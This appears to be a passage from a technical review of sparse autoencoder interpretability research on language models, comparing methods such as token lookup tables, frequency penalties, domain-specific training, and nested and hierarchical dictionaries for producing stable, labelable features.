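The last group covers features that fire on 2.7% to 59% of tokens, so it includes the dense ones. Random initialization probably doesn't explain any of these features that lack labels, because training arrives at nearly the same directions each time. However, Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared features that fired more often than the typical shared one.

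### Crowded directions

Superposition may explain some of the unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable features are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable features. They also found that unstable features from different SAEs lie in much the same region, even though the individual features don't recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data that had 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, eight of them present at a time. They gave 80 concepts general directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane, which is an extreme case of superposition. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature for one of the other 20 reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time. When so many concepts share two dimensions, different sets of features can reconstruct the activations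 about equally well. They caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way.

Lim and colleagues expected a similar result in Pythia-70M but found the reverse. They measured how crowded a feature is by its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. If you pick a stable and an unstable feature at random, the stable one is more crowded 82% of the time but more frequent only 61% of the time.

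The matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches did not, so crowded features don't seem stable only because another SAE happens to have some feature nearby. Overlapping directions alone therefore don't make features unreliable, which counts against the simplest version of the superposition explanation. But crowding among learned features is only an indirect measure of crowding among the model's concepts, since an SAE can split a single concept into many similar features.

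### A lookup table for tokens

One way to reduce frequency bias is to stop features from having to represent common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table to the SAE's decoder with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = Df + c + vₜ

Here vₜ is the table's vector for the current token t. It starts as the activation the token produces on its own, and training adjusts it. The encoder stays the same, so features can still respond to a token, but doing so improves the reconstruction less.

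In the four-feature example from the introduction, "the" had the activation (2, 1), and the decoder used features 1 and 3 to reconstruct it. If the table supplies feature 1's contribution, (1.3, 0), for every "the", the features only have to reconstruct the remaining (0.7, 1). Feature 3 can do this almost perfectly on its own at a strength of 1.22.

The features changed as intended. In the GPT-2 small layer 8 SAEs that had a table, fewer than 5% of features fired strongly on any single token presented alone. These SAEs also needed about 25% fewer active features to match the reconstruction error of ordinary SAEs.

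Dooms and Wilhelm then scored 20 features from each SAE by hand, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They rated each feature from 1 to 5 on consistency, which measures how well its examples fit one pattern, and on complexity, which ranges from single tokens to deeper meanings.

| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Sparsity penalty, with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
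| Fixed number active | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Fixed number active, with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Public SAE, no table | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Complexity rose in both comparisons, while consistency rose in one and fell slightly in the other. Consistency matters more for labelling, since a feature with no consistent pattern can't have an accurate label. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that samples of 20 are too small to settle the question. A mistake in their reconstruction experiment also left the table untrained in the SAE with a sparsity penalty, and they may have scored that same SAE here.

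They also sorted about 25 features from the SAE that had both a table and a fixed number of active features. They could not identify two of them, and they set aside four more that never fired strongly. In the public SAE, they had been unsure about two of 21. The table clearly changed what the features represent, but there is no sign that it reduced the number of features without labels.

Adding the table targets token identity more precisely than most other interventions, but it also gives the SAE many more parameters. Training still gives common patterns as much weight as before. "The" in mathematical text is just as frequent, so the SAE can still gain from a feature for that combination.

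### Penalizing features that fire often

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove dense features directly. A JumpReLU SAE normally has a penalty proportional to the number of active features. Averaged over tokens, this number is the sum of the firing frequencies:

λ(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

Two features that each fire on 10% of tokens cost the same as one that fires on 19% and another that fires on 1%. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage dense features as long as others fire less often. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so the total penalty has the form

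λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the added term becomes important. If p₀ is 10%, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1% more than before. One that fires on 10% costs twice as much, and one that fires on 50% costs six times as much.

In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 20 of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most dense features and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty at the same number of active features, but still compared well with other types of SAE.

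Smith and colleagues measured interpretability only with automated scores, and the result depends on how they averaged those scores. If 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8, while one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.1, the plain average is 0.79. Weighting each score by the feature's firing frequency lowers the average to 0.22, which better reflects what a person would see among the features active on an ordinary sentence.

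The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern. When features were weighted by how often they fired, SAEs with the new penalty tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, but another type of SAE scored best when few features were active. In all the SAEs, features that fired more often tended to score lower, although some frequent features in the SAEs with the new penalty were interpretable.

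Smith and colleagues doubt that removing dense features is always desirable, because some may have a meaning nobody has found yet. The penalty may also just split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. If the new features fired on separate tokens and had the same low score as the original, their combined weight would equal the original's, so splitting alone would not raise the weighted average. The improvement suggests that something else also changed, but the scores don't show what.

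This experiment isolates the effect of how often features fire, not how often words appear. A feature that fires only on "the" doesn't fire often enough to be dense, so the penalty would affect it much less. A better score would therefore show that dense features were a problem, but not that function words had caused the problem.

### Changing the training text

Another approach is to change how often concepts appear. Song and colleagues did this with artificial data that contained 800 concepts in ten groups of 80. The most common group was ten times as frequent as the rarest, and the SAE had only 80 features. The number of features that matched each group was roughly proportional to p^1.4, where p is the group's frequency, so the most common group got about 25 times as many features as the rarest. Its features also matched the true concepts better.

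This bias is stronger than the one in Michaud and colleagues' formula, where the exponent is at most 1. Their formula divides up features within concepts, whereas here most concepts had no feature at all. The artificial data contain no words, so frequency alone can shift an SAE's capacity towards common concepts. The features for common concepts were also more accurate, which doesn't fit the claim that frequency makes features hard to label.

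Training on specialized text should help the autoencoder learn rare concepts for the same reason. If the rare technical term from the earlier example made up 0.1% of tokens instead of 0.001%, its feature would lower the average loss 100 times as much.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a way to make rare concepts more common in an SAE's training data. Researchers start with a few examples of a topic, such as toxic language, retrieve related passages from the language model's training data, and continue training an existing general SAE on those passages. Selecting passages this way also changes which concepts occur together, which can change how features mix them.

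Smith and colleagues tested a similar idea on chat models. They took SAEs they had trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts and continued training them on real conversations. To check whether the SAEs had a feature for harmful intent, they used single features to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the examples used to choose the features.

The additional training closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train with labelled examples on the model's full activations. The probe was almost perfect, so the activations contained the information even though no single feature captured it as well. Some of the information was missing from the autoencoder's reconstructions. A probe trained on the reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new kinds of request than one trained on the activations, and the additional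 training reduced this difference only to 0.039.

In one version, Smith and colleagues switched to conversations before the original training ended, so that the total number of training steps stayed the same. This version worked about as well as the others, which suggests that the new text caused the improvement, not the extra steps. Automated label scores rose slightly in some versions but fell when the researchers reset some features to random values to make room for new ones.

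The linear probe result also shows that an SAE may not isolate a concept people care about even after training on suitable text, so frequency isn't the only obstacle. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may be a combination of many simpler concepts, or that the SAE is bad at learning it.

### Wider dictionaries

Widening an SAE's dictionary reduces hedging, the mixing of concepts that occurs when an SAE has too few features, but it increases absorption.

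Features also become less reproducible as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs trained with different random seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features. Song and colleagues used artificial data to compare reproducibility with how well features matched the true concepts.

| Features in the SAE | True concepts | Similarity to true concepts | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
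| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many features as concepts, the SAE found the concepts almost perfectly. But several features could match the same concept, and SAEs with different seeds used the spare features differently. With too few features, both measures were worse. The comparison changes both the number of concepts and the SAE's width, so it doesn't show the effect of width alone.

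In a real model, widening an SAE also gives common concepts more features, so a change in the share of features with labels could have several causes.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general features intact in a wide dictionary. The first m₁ features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

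L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ features. General concepts do the most to reduce the error of a small dictionary, so they tend to occupy the early features.

The earlier "state" example shows why this discourages absorption. The feature for "sta" had the direction (1, 0), "state" had the activation (1, 1), and absorption reduced the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ whenever "state" occurred. Suppose the "sta" feature must also reconstruct the activation by itself. Its squared error is 1 if it fires on "state" and 2 if it doesn't, as absorption requires. Absorption now adds 1 to the squared error and takes 0.59λ off the sparsity penalty, so it raises the loss unless λ is greater than about 1.7.

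*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs with an average of 40 active features per token. The nested SAEs had much less absorption and less similar decoder directions, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes Gemma 2 2B results from SAEBench, a collection of automated tests. Nested SAEs were among the best at detecting known concepts with a few features, and their results held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

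These results isolate the effect of nesting fairly well, but they don't show whether people can label more of the features. Nesting may also increase hedging, because the first m₁ features have to work as a small SAE. In the "state" example, including a little of what is specific to "state" in the "sta" feature could lower that feature's error.

### Hierarchical dictionaries

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the relationship between general and specific concepts into the SAE itself. Each general feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 specific features. For example, a general feature for marriage has specific features for divorce and engagement. The small SAE runs only when the general feature is active, and only one of its features can fire at a time. Because a specific feature can't fire without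 its general feature, it can't replace the general feature the way it does in absorption.

Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. Reconstruction was better than in ordinary SAEs. In a standard test based on the first letters of words, absorption was also lower and increased more slowly with width.

They also tested for duplicate features, such as separate ones for a French and an English full stop. They translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. The table gives the average number of features that appeared in only one of the two lists. A score of 0 means the lists were identical, and 16 means they had no features in common.

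| Languages | Ordinary SAE | Hierarchical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| English and German | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| French and Spanish | 7.2 | 5.7 |

The lists still differed considerably, but the hierarchical SAE shared more features between languages in every comparison. This matters especially for frequent tokens such as punctuation and function words, which exist in every language, because an SAE can use separate features for each language's version.

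Muchane and colleagues looked at examples and judged the features to be at least as good as those of ordinary SAEs, but they did not run a blind rating. They still found some general features hard to interpret. Their SAEs have more features in total than ordinary ones, also require the general features to reconstruct the activation on their own, and add a penalty that discourages overlap between them. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement.
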